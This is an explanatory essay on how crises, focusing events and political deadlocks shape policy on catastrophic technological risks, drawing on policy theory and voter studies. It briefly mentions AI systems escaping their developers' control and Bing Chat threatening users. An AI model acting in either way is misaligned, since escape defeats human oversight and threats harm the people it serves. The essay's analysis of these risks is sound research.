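# How crises shift policy on catastrophic technological risks, and how several large reforms can be pursued together

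## What counts as a crisis, a catastrophic risk and a policy change

Crisis-driven policy change means making new laws, treaties or institutions in response to an accident, an attack or a scare. Scholars of public policy have studied it for about half a century, mostly through hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and industrial accidents. It matters for dangerous technologies because governments often have few rules for the gravest dangers until something goes wrong. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. Several described existing governance as highly reactive and said better systems would have to wait for a disaster of some size. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, but those who held this view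 came from quite different institutions and from both fields.

People who want stricter rules usually want several of them. They can seek a package, which lawmakers accept or reject in a single decision, or a sequence, in which each reform should make the next one easier.

### Catastrophic technological risk

A catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology causes harm on a national or global scale. Such harm is usually rare and has little or no precedent. Examples include a war between two nuclear-armed states and the release of a highly infectious pathogen built from a published method. An example in AI might be a system that escapes its developer's control and disables a country's power grids.

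Legislators have set very different thresholds for catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. *Senate Report 117-254*, on a bill to prepare for such events, calls them unlikely and difficult to foresee.

California's threshold is far lower. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it covers a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the law also sets a damage threshold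 of $1 billion. It lists the kinds of conduct the law covers, including expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the developer's control.

A higher threshold for what counts as a catastrophe leaves fewer past cases to study. Many industrial accidents have killed more than 50 people, but none has set back civilisation worldwide. Evidence about responses to the largest risks therefore has to come from smaller events.

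### Crises, near misses, focusing events and warning shots

These terms overlap, and one event can earn all of them.

A *crisis* is a period in which decision-makers perceive a serious threat, little time to respond and great uncertainty. It can pass without the feared harm. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders on both sides faced all three conditions. The episode was also a *near miss*, an event in which grave harm almost happened. Some near misses never become public. If officers at a missile base catch a false alarm and tell nobody outside the base, voters and legislators can't react to it.

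The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 and applied it loosely to disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argued that this was too broad. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats this definition as the standard one in disaster research. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of them change which issues dominate their field, and that they can prompt interest groups to act.

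Researchers still disagree about what counts as a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes COVID-19 as a prime example of a global one. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it was not one in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it did not strike suddenly, and it was not confined to one place. But they also found that it had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the US media, so a slow emergency can evidently capture attention without meeting the definition. They see no clear line between slow and sudden events, since the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic grew over a few months and affected governments much as a sudden shock does.

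Whether an event is a *warning shot* depends on what people infer from it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes a strict definition, covering only global catastrophes that raise concern about later ones, and notes that many writers use the term for any event that raises concern. The term is most useful in a sense between these two, for an event that makes a larger future danger believable without being the full catastrophe. One example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down and released some radioactive gas. The harm was too small to measure, and Americans had to imagine what a full meltdown would do.

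The inference from a crisis to a technology's dangers does not have to be sound. AI Impacts rates mad cow disease as having low relevance to the dangers of genetically modified crops, but lists it among the events that turned Europeans against them. Opposition to the crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon wanted to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others that look just as pressing. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he built on a 1972 model by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described organisations as "collections of choices looking for problems". They argued that solutions often exist before anyone has a problem to attach them to.

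In Kingdon's version, three streams of activity run side by side.

- **Problems.** Many conditions compete for attention. Officials learn of them through indicators (statistics such as accident rates), through feedback on existing programmes, and through focusing events.
- **Proposals**, which Kingdon called the policy stream. Experts, officials and campaigners work out possible measures, often for years and with no immediate prospect of success.
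- **Politics.** This covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and the national mood as elected officials read it.

A policy window is a short period in which the three can come together and a large change that was blocked becomes possible. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs invest time, energy and resources in a particular policy and show others that it addresses the current problem.

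Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to the next problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist in advance. This makes the proposals stream more important than it looks. In their account, many policy windows open but most close unused. A drafted proposal, meaning a bill, treaty text or plan written before the crisis, can save weeks while a window is open.

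The popularity of the multiple streams framework has encouraged loose use. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) counts 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that scholars share its vocabulary but not its definitions. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) similarly argues that most scholars apply it superficially. Once a law has passed, an analyst looking back can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, and conclude that a window was open. The framework explains a reform only if the analyst can describe each stream as it was before the vote, and can point to cases where one was missing and the reform failed.

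### Long stability and occasional jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed US policy in many fields over decades and found that most policies barely change from year to year, while a few change abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) sets out their explanation at length, starting from limited attention. A government can deal with thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists, because Congress and the president can take up only a few at a time. When one interest dominates a specialist community, they call this a policy monopoly, and a simple, attractive public image usually protects it. Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with progress and technical expertise. When opponents associated it with danger and environmental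 damage, new participants felt entitled to intervene and the monopoly began to collapse.

Attention to a problem can then generate more attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings about crime rose together in the United States. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists.

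Budget changes are similarly uneven. In the Danish budget of 1985–86, the median change across programmes was 1.4 percent, but energy and environment lost more than 20 percent, while the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13 percent (Breunig 2006). Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared several countries and proposed that budget changes follow one general form and that institutions determine how extreme the jumps are.

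That form was a power law, under which each doubling in the size of a change makes it rarer by the same factor. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, warned against the usual shortcut of inferring a power law from a plot with logarithmic axes. The exact curve is therefore in doubt, but the mixture of small changes and rare large ones does not depend on it.

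Minor events can accumulate and set off a large reform, just as a single disaster can. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where a steady trickle of grains can end in a landslide.

### Six steps from attention to lasting safety

"Policy changed after the accident" can mean almost anything from a hearing to a lasting fall in deaths. A six-step scale distinguishes these meanings.

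1. **Attention:** the public, the press or lawmakers take up the danger.
2. **Proposal:** someone formally puts forward a specific measure, such as a bill or a treaty text.
3. **Adoption:** a legislature, an agency or a group of states approves it.
4. **Implementation:** officials fund the measure, staff it and enforce it.
5. **Reduced risk:** the harm becomes less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been.
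6. **Durability:** the reduction lasts after attention has moved on and governments have changed.

There is some reason to expect change to be harder at later stages of policymaking. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) studied government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They found that institutional friction, the resistance to change created by rules and procedures, increases further along the policy cycle. Their study was not specifically about disasters, but a disaster bill has to pass through the same institutions.

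Adoption is the easiest step to count, but it is a poor guide to the other steps. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that a government has learned anything. Many such laws give more money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes work. A cosmetic change is a visible response that leaves the risk about the same. It reaches step three and perhaps step four, but never step five. Conversely, a company can make its product safer without any new law. For rare catastrophes, step five is the hardest to establish, because a decade without one may be due to good rules or to luck.

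Policy changes can be hard to sustain. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm fades as people begin to see what a solution would cost. But new institutions can outlast the alarm, as Baumgartner and Jones observed, so reformers have a reason to create an agency or a standing duty while they have the votes.

An invented case shows how an event can reach step two and stop. A company that makes DNA to order ships fragments of a dangerous virus to a customer whose identity it never checked. A laboratory worker falls ill, and two nurses die before doctors contain the outbreak. The story leads the news for three weeks. A biosecurity researcher has spent years drafting a law that would require such companies to screen their customers, and in the fourth week a senator introduces it. The problem is clear and the proposal is ready, but political support is missing. The bill cannot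 advance without the committee chair's agreement, which makes him a veto player. Several DNA companies have plants in his state, and he asks for a study of the costs. In the seventh week a large bank fails, and reporters and staff turn to that instead. The session ends without a vote, so customers can still order the fragments without being screened.

### Why cause is hard to establish

The effect of crises on policy is hard to judge for two reasons. The first is that writers tend to choose famous cases because policy changed, which makes crises look more powerful than they are. Of the 12 entries in the AI Impacts collection, only the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory is listed as causing no significant policy change, and only extreme weather is listed as having an unclear effect. But DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters prompt little mobilisation. The second reason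 is that reform was often under way already. The United States founded its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities had dropped many planned reactors before the accident, so AI Impacts credits it only with reinforcing a trend. An event may also change the date of a reform more than its substance. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Even a detailed record of events may not show what caused a change. In the case of American crime policy, Baumgartner and Jones could not say whether the press, the public or Congress influenced the others. A fair test would start with a list of events chosen without regard to what followed, and would compare policy after each one with the course it was already on.

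## Theories of why ordinary politics stalls and how a crisis could end the stall

Crediting a crisis with breaking a deadlock requires some idea of why the deadlock existed. Economists and political scientists have proposed several causes, and each implies that a crisis would have to change something different. Some imply that even a frightening event would change very little.

### Lobbies, short terms and free riders

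In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and spare 50 million people an expected loss of $4 each. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $100 million. But each company has reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $4. Each citizen can also leave the work to others, since everybody benefits if the rule passes.

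A disaster can upset this balance by making ordinary people think they have more at stake. It can also create a small group with a great deal at stake, the victims and their families, who know who they are and can organise. A near miss has no victims, so by Olson's reasoning it should do less to offset a lobby than an equally serious accident would.

Short terms of office also discourage prevention. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, its chance over a four-year term is about 4 percent. A president who spends nothing on prevention therefore has about a 96 percent chance of leaving office without a disaster, and can spend the money on things voters can see. Voters also seem to reward spending on relief more than spending on prevention. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams in an interview that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because emergencies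 look like unpredictable exceptions when budgets are set. Another interviewee blamed lack of time more than bad incentives, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

The difficulty between countries is free riding. Suppose each of ten similar countries is considering a safeguard that costs it 3 and reduces the danger by an amount worth 1 to every country. Each safeguard produces total benefits of 10, but the country that pays for it gets back only 1 and ends up 2 worse off. Each country therefore does best if the other nine act and it doesn't, even though each would be 7 better off if all ten acted than if none did. A scare that doubles the value of the safeguard doesn't solve the problem, because each country would still pay 3 to get 2. Competition for business can raise the cost further. The director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that rules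 in one country might encourage companies to go where there are none.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, use the term "commons catastrophe" for cases in which the people who create a danger are mostly the people who would suffer from it. They point out that such a problem is easier to solve when a few parties control what many people do. Billions of people may have used sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, but only a few companies made the gases, and those companies kept the losses fairly modest by acting together.

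### Risks that give no experience to learn from

The standard example of a "tragedy of the commons" is fishing fleets exhausting a shared fishery. Societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn from experience to act together, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary by the Cambridge research centre CSER of a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. Fishing fleets can learn this way because everyone sees the catch shrink and the fleets have another season in which to do better.

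Rare catastrophes don't offer that chance, and Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that people misjudge and mismanage them as a result. A country that faces a 1 percent annual risk has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 years unharmed, so half a century of calm is weak evidence that the risk is low. Wiener also suggested that experts worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, although the public tends to fear familiar, vivid dangers more than experts do.

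A warning shot could supply some of the missing experience with less harm. For the very largest risks, though, the first full-scale event may leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Wiener argues for acting in advance because of this inability to learn, and does not think uncertainty alone would justify it. He also does not favour every precaution, because a measure against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

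False alarms are another drawback of acting early. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine officials who order people off a barrier island whenever a disastrous hurricane has a 5 percent chance of striking. The policy may well be sensible, but if the forecasts are accurate, 19 out of 20 evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. Residents may then start ignoring the warnings, including one that comes before a disastrous hurricane.

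### Veto players

In some deadlocks, everybody has thought about the danger but they want different things. George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body who must agree before the status quo can change. Constitutions create some veto players, such as presidents and second chambers, and party politics creates others, such as the members of a governing coalition. Change is harder when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart.

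Protection against a technology can be placed on a line from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest available). In a hypothetical case, three veto players want policy at 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is closest to its own ideal. All three believe that current rules provide protection of 4.

| Player's ideal | Outcomes it prefers to 4 | Outcomes it prefers to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Between 0 and 4 | Between 0 and 4 |
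| 5 | Between 4 and 6 | Between 0 and 10 |
| 9 | Above 4 | Above 0 |

With the status quo at 4, the first player wants weaker protection and the other two want stronger protection, so no change pleases all three. Then an accident shows that the rules actually provide 0. All three now prefer any point between 0 and 4 to the status quo, even though none of them has changed its mind about how much protection it wants.

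The outcome within that range depends on who makes the proposal, so it matters who has a draft ready. If the least demanding player can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 2, whereas either of the others would propose something just under 4.

A crisis breaks the stall only if it is large enough to leave even the least demanding veto player wanting more protection, which may be one reason so many accidents change little. In this example, any status quo between 2 and 9 is stable. If the accident had shown that the rules provide 3, the deadlock would have continued, because the first player would still have had more protection than it wanted. A fourth player who wanted policy at 1 would narrow the acceptable reforms to those between 0 and 2, but would not restore the deadlock.

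### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a reform can fail because voters are unsure which of them would gain, even when everyone knows that most would and nobody minds taking a risk. Before then, economists had usually explained the failure of useful reforms by the political strength of those who would lose.

Scaled up to 100 voters, their example works as follows. Forty voters know that they will gain 10 each. Among the other 60, 20 will gain 10 and 40 will lose 10, but none of them knows which group he or she is in. Each of the 60 works out the average result:

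(20 × 10 − 40 × 10) / 60 = −3.3

All 60 vote no, and the reform loses 40 to 60. If everyone had known the outcome in advance, the reform would have passed 60 to 40, with a total gain of 200.

Voters also don't learn who would have gained from a reform they reject, so the next vote should go the same way. Mistakenly passing a reform that hurts the majority is easier to correct. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, 90 of 100 voters are uncertain and vote yes because a few of them stand to gain a lot. Seventy then turn out to have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next opportunity. The status quo therefore has an advantage over time, even though uncertainty can push a single vote in either direction.

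Fernandez and Rodrik take their evidence from trade policy. Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s all opened their economies under authoritarian governments. Businesses opposed the new policy at first but later became its strongest defenders. Fernandez and Rodrik also observe that large trade reforms have nearly always come with a change of regime or an economic crisis. These histories fit the theory but barely test it, because they are all prominent cases in which reform happened.

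A crisis could change the result of the vote by making the status quo worse. Suppose that keeping the status quo now leaves everyone 4 worse off than before, and that the reform would avoid this loss. Compared with the status quo, winners now gain 14 from the reform and losers lose 6. The average gain for the 60 uncertain voters rises to about 0.7, so the reform passes unanimously, although 40 of them will still lose from it.

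In *The Role of Political Partisanship During Economic Crises*, Galasso argues that a large economic crisis makes reform more urgent because the status quo becomes more harmful. But the crisis also makes entrepreneurs, workers and pensioners less sure of their own prospects and more inclined to demand protection. Which effect is stronger may depend on the ideology of the party in power.

Ciccone's (2001) reply to Fernandez and Rodrik, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, disputed that uncertainty favours the status quo at all. In his simpler example, where every voter is equally unsure, uncertainty blocked only policies that would have reduced total income. He also pointed out that in Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model, some workers who would have voted against a reform move into the industries that benefit once it passes, and then vote to keep it. Individual uncertainty remains a possible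 cause of delay, but after this reply we can't assume that it generally works against reform.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

Sometimes all sides agree that a policy cannot last and still do nothing for years. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied this delay in governments with large deficits and high inflation. They modeled it as a *war of attrition*, which biologists use to describe two animals fighting over a prize. Each group hopes that the other will tire first and accept most of the cost of reform. Alesina and Drazen rejected the common explanation that countries wait until things get really bad. Everyone can see the deterioration coming, so that explanation would require some countries to be less rational than others.

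In the model, one group ends up paying more than half of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the delay hurts it but can only guess how much it hurts the other. At every moment, each group compares the harm it would suffer by holding out a little longer with its expected gain, which is the chance that the other group is about to give in multiplied by how much it would benefit if that happened.

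In an invented example, the reform costs 100 in total, of which the group that concedes pays 75 and the other pays 25. Outlasting the rival is therefore worth 50. If another month of inflation costs a group 5, it will hold out as long as it thinks the rival has more than a 10 percent chance of conceding that month. As months pass without a concession, the group concludes that the rival is tougher than it had hoped, its estimate falls below 10 percent, and it gives in. In a more polarised country, where the loser pays 90 and the winner 10, outlasting the rival is worth 80, so the group will hold out until its estimate drops to about 6 percent.

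After the First World War, politicians in France, Germany and Italy agreed that they had to reduce large deficits, but the right wanted indirect taxes and proportional income taxes, while the left wanted levies on capital and more progressive income taxes. France stabilised in 1926 with a programme much like the one its prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, had proposed in 1924. Israel's successful plan of July 1985 also contained many measures its government had previously rejected. In such cases the proposals hardly changed, but one side became weaker or more willing to pay. In France and Italy, the burden fell disproportionately on the working class.

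In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, Drazen and Grilli (1990) concluded that a crisis can leave a society better off. In the invented example, suppose that inflation worsens until each month of deadlock costs a group 15 instead of 5. The group now concedes unless it sees at least a 30 percent chance that its rival will concede first. If the deadlock then ends after 10 months instead of 40, the group's total cost falls from 200 to 150, even though each month costs three times as much. If the deadlock still lasts 20 months, the total rises to 300 and the crisis has done net harm.

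Drazen and Grilli also considered indexation, which raises wages and other payments along with prices. Indexation makes inflation easier to live with, so it delays reform and allows inflation to rise. In their model, it leaves expected welfare unchanged.

Catastrophic technological risks fit this theory less well than inflation does. Inflation hurts the groups every month they wait, whereas an unregulated technology may not harm them until a disaster happens, so they have little reason to concede. Drazen and Grilli's argument also holds only if the crisis does less damage than further delay would, which is much easier to imagine with a year of high inflation than with a deadly pandemic.

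The evidence on whether crises speed up economic reform is mixed. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, studied a large sample of countries and found that governments were more likely to stabilise deficits and inflation during crises. They were also more likely to do so when newly in office, when one party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints, which is consistent with veto player theory. But Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), in *Policies in Hard Times*, found that financial crises were associated with slower structural reform. Both results can be right, because a government that runs out of money has to address its deficit but can postpone changes to how its markets work. A new safety regime for a technology looks more like the kind of reform a government can postpone.

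### Attention that comes late and then overshoots

These models mostly assume that people respond sensibly to what they know, but Baumgartner and Jones doubt that governments do. They argue that governments' limited attention keeps most policies stable but also makes governments overreact when they do notice a sign of trouble.

Suppose a danger grows by one unit a year, and lawmakers notice a problem only when policy has fallen ten units behind. They do nothing for nine years. In the tenth, they try to clear the whole backlog at once, with the latest accident dominating their view of the problem, and they may overcorrect by a wide margin. The size of the reform then depends on the backlog as well as the accident. The same accident might have led to nothing in the third year. Lawmakers may also tailor the rules so closely to the last disaster that they are poorly suited to the next one.

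### Blame, routine and lasting powers

In the veto player example, everyone accepts that the existing rules provide no protection, but in practice the player who wanted policy at 2 has good reason to dispute this. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, in *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), analysed 15 crises as contests over what had happened, who was responsible and what should follow. Office-holders try to escape blame and defend their policies, while their critics try to hold them responsible and advance their own policies. A minister who convinces the public that one careless operator caused an accident can dismiss the operator and keep the rules as they are.

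Even leaders who accept that something went badly wrong may prefer a return to routine. Boin and 't Hart argued in *Public Leadership in Times of Crisis* (2003) that handling an emergency and reforming afterwards make conflicting demands on the same people. The public expects leaders to offer reassurance and restore normal life during an emergency, but reform requires them to argue that the problem was already part of normal life.

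Large changes can also make policy worse. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described how the US government expanded during the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each emergency it shrank but stayed larger than it would otherwise have been, an effect he compared to a ratchet. New programmes acquire staff and beneficiaries who will defend them, and citizens get used to powers they would once have resisted. In 1943, for instance, Congress required employers to withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do. The same effect would protect both a good safety agency after public alarm had faded and a surveillance power that an emergency had seemed to justify.

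### Treaties that came before any disaster

A stall can end without a disaster, since governments have at least twice signed a treaty against a harm that had not yet happened. In 1959, before anyone had fought a war in Antarctica, 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. They agreed to keep the continent free of military bases and weapons tests, and banned nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the Moon. Countries agreed to it before anyone had dropped a bomb from orbit.

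The theories offer some reasons why these agreements were possible. Few companies or military commands had much invested in an armed Antarctica or in orbiting bombs, so there was little organised opposition. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty neither recognised nor rejected their claims, so no claimant had to concede. Uncertainty may also have helped, because neither superpower could know who would win an arms race in space, and a ban protected both from losing it.

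Fear still played some part, at least in the later treaty. It came less than five years after the Cuban missile crisis, and in July 1962 an American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites. The two treaties are good evidence that governments can act before the particular disaster they want to prevent. But they are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such early attempts fail.

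### Waiting for evidence

People who propose rules before a disaster have to defend them without the evidence it would provide. In 2024, how much evidence to require before regulating became a central dispute in American AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the views of several people who wanted to wait, then argues against them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors held that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until they understood how much danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that nobody could give a meaningful probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because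 there were no past data to check it against.

These objections are serious because a mistaken rule can stop useful work and direct scarce staff towards the wrong danger. If Higgs is right, the rule may also be hard to remove.

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that biases in the available evidence make some risks look smaller than they are. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report that outside researchers could learn from. Harms that are hard to measure also attract less research. A run of successes can also lead people to underestimate a risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

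Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries used scientific doubt to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors who called for a high standard of evidence had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, and it fits Olson's account of who has reason to lobby, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

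The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or submit to outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly, while the United States had only one, a government institute for AI safety.

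Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. Critics may call the measures burdensome, but major developers had already publicly promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. Others may fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that stricter rules were justified.

Their proposal also addresses the problem that Fernandez and Rodrik identified, because voters and officials learn from a modest rule that passes, which they can't do with an ambitious one that fails. But registering models does not make them safer, and reporting rules will not reveal a danger in time if the first clear evidence of it is the catastrophe itself. The case for waiting is strongest when evidence will probably arrive through smaller accidents and a late rule can still work, and weakest for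 the risks that Wiener describes, where no smaller accident may come first.

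## Statistical studies of voters, disasters and reform

Statistical studies can include the crises that changed nothing as well as the famous ones that led to reform. The useful studies concern natural disasters and economic crises, because there have been thousands of floods and many currency crises but only a handful of large technological accidents.

### Whether voters reward prevention

The claim that voters reward disaster relief but ignore prevention comes mainly from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009). Healy and Malhotra matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with each county's disaster damage and federal disaster spending over the three years before each election. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter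 training and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and removed anything that affected the whole country in a given election year, so neither a county's lasting party loyalty nor a national recession could produce the result.

Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the vote for the president's party. Gaining one vote took an estimated $27,000 of relief, while preparedness spending gained no votes. Relief earned votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and grants to local authorities for work such as clearing debris had no detectable effect. Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

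Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. When preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was 1 percent higher, damage in the current cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, that meant spending an extra $6.7 million to avoid $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 saved per dollar spent, within a single four-year cycle. A levee keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the previous one. The benefits are roughly $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on, which add up to about $15 per dollar spent.

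The $15 figure is very uncertain. Applying the same arithmetic to the margin of error around the 0.105 gives a range of about $3 to $27. A policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, gives experts' estimates as $4 to $15. Prevention saves more than it costs even at the bottom of either range. Healy and Malhotra also note that their figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less than that average.

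Their data also allow a direct test of whether disasters change policy. When damage in a county rose, relief rose too, but preparedness spending did not increase significantly. The lack of a significant increase is more striking because, until 1995, federal policy directed some preparedness money to places recently hit by a disaster.

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was an exception for a while. Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. In 2006 California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although the storm had struck the other side of the country. Experts had been warning about California's levees since at least January 2005, months before the storm. Concern in New Orleans faded quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding.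 By mid-2008 only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, so concern probably fell by less than the difference between these figures.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. People who said that a disaster had affected their household in the past ten years gave about as much as everyone else. Because memories can be unreliable, Bechtel and Mannino also looked up injuries and economic damage from disasters where each respondent lived, and again found no clear relationship with support for preparedness. Patience was a better predictor, with the most patient respondents giving about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

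These comparisons cannot prove that experience has no effect. People who settle on a flood plain may have been less worried about floods to begin with, and a disaster might only have raised their concern to the average. Bechtel and Mannino's evidence about information is stronger because they randomly chose who received it. They told one group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave about $49 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million from people who were told nothing.

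In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million. Average support was 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and about 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. Both experiments moved opinion in the expected direction, but the shifts were small given how attractive prevention was made to look.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that the public cares little about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 percent said relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The preference held after respondents were given a list of arguments for relief, and it was still strong in a second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 had become less prominent.

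Gilens and colleagues then asked respondents to judge imaginary governors running for re-election, and told them that any extra spending had required higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

Survey respondents can favour prevention without paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness on general election ballots. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures referred to general election voters between 1990 and 2016. With only 11 measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference. Legislators may also have waited for a favourable moment, and some of the votes followed a disaster. Still, voters were clearly willing to pay for prevention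 when asked directly.

Politicians may not realise that voters support disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported paying less attention to voters' views on preparedness than on relief. Gilens and colleagues, summarising the study, report that after members of the public learned how much their state was spending, they wanted on average about six times as much for both purposes. Information about past losses could also increase support for preparedness, which fits Bechtel and Mannino's finding that facts about costs affect opinion more reliably than living through a disaster does.

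These results can be reconciled, because a voter can favour levees without rewarding the president who funded them. Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted when most of them probably knew little about federal spending on flood control in their county. Gilens and colleagues studied what people wanted after someone had told them about the spending.

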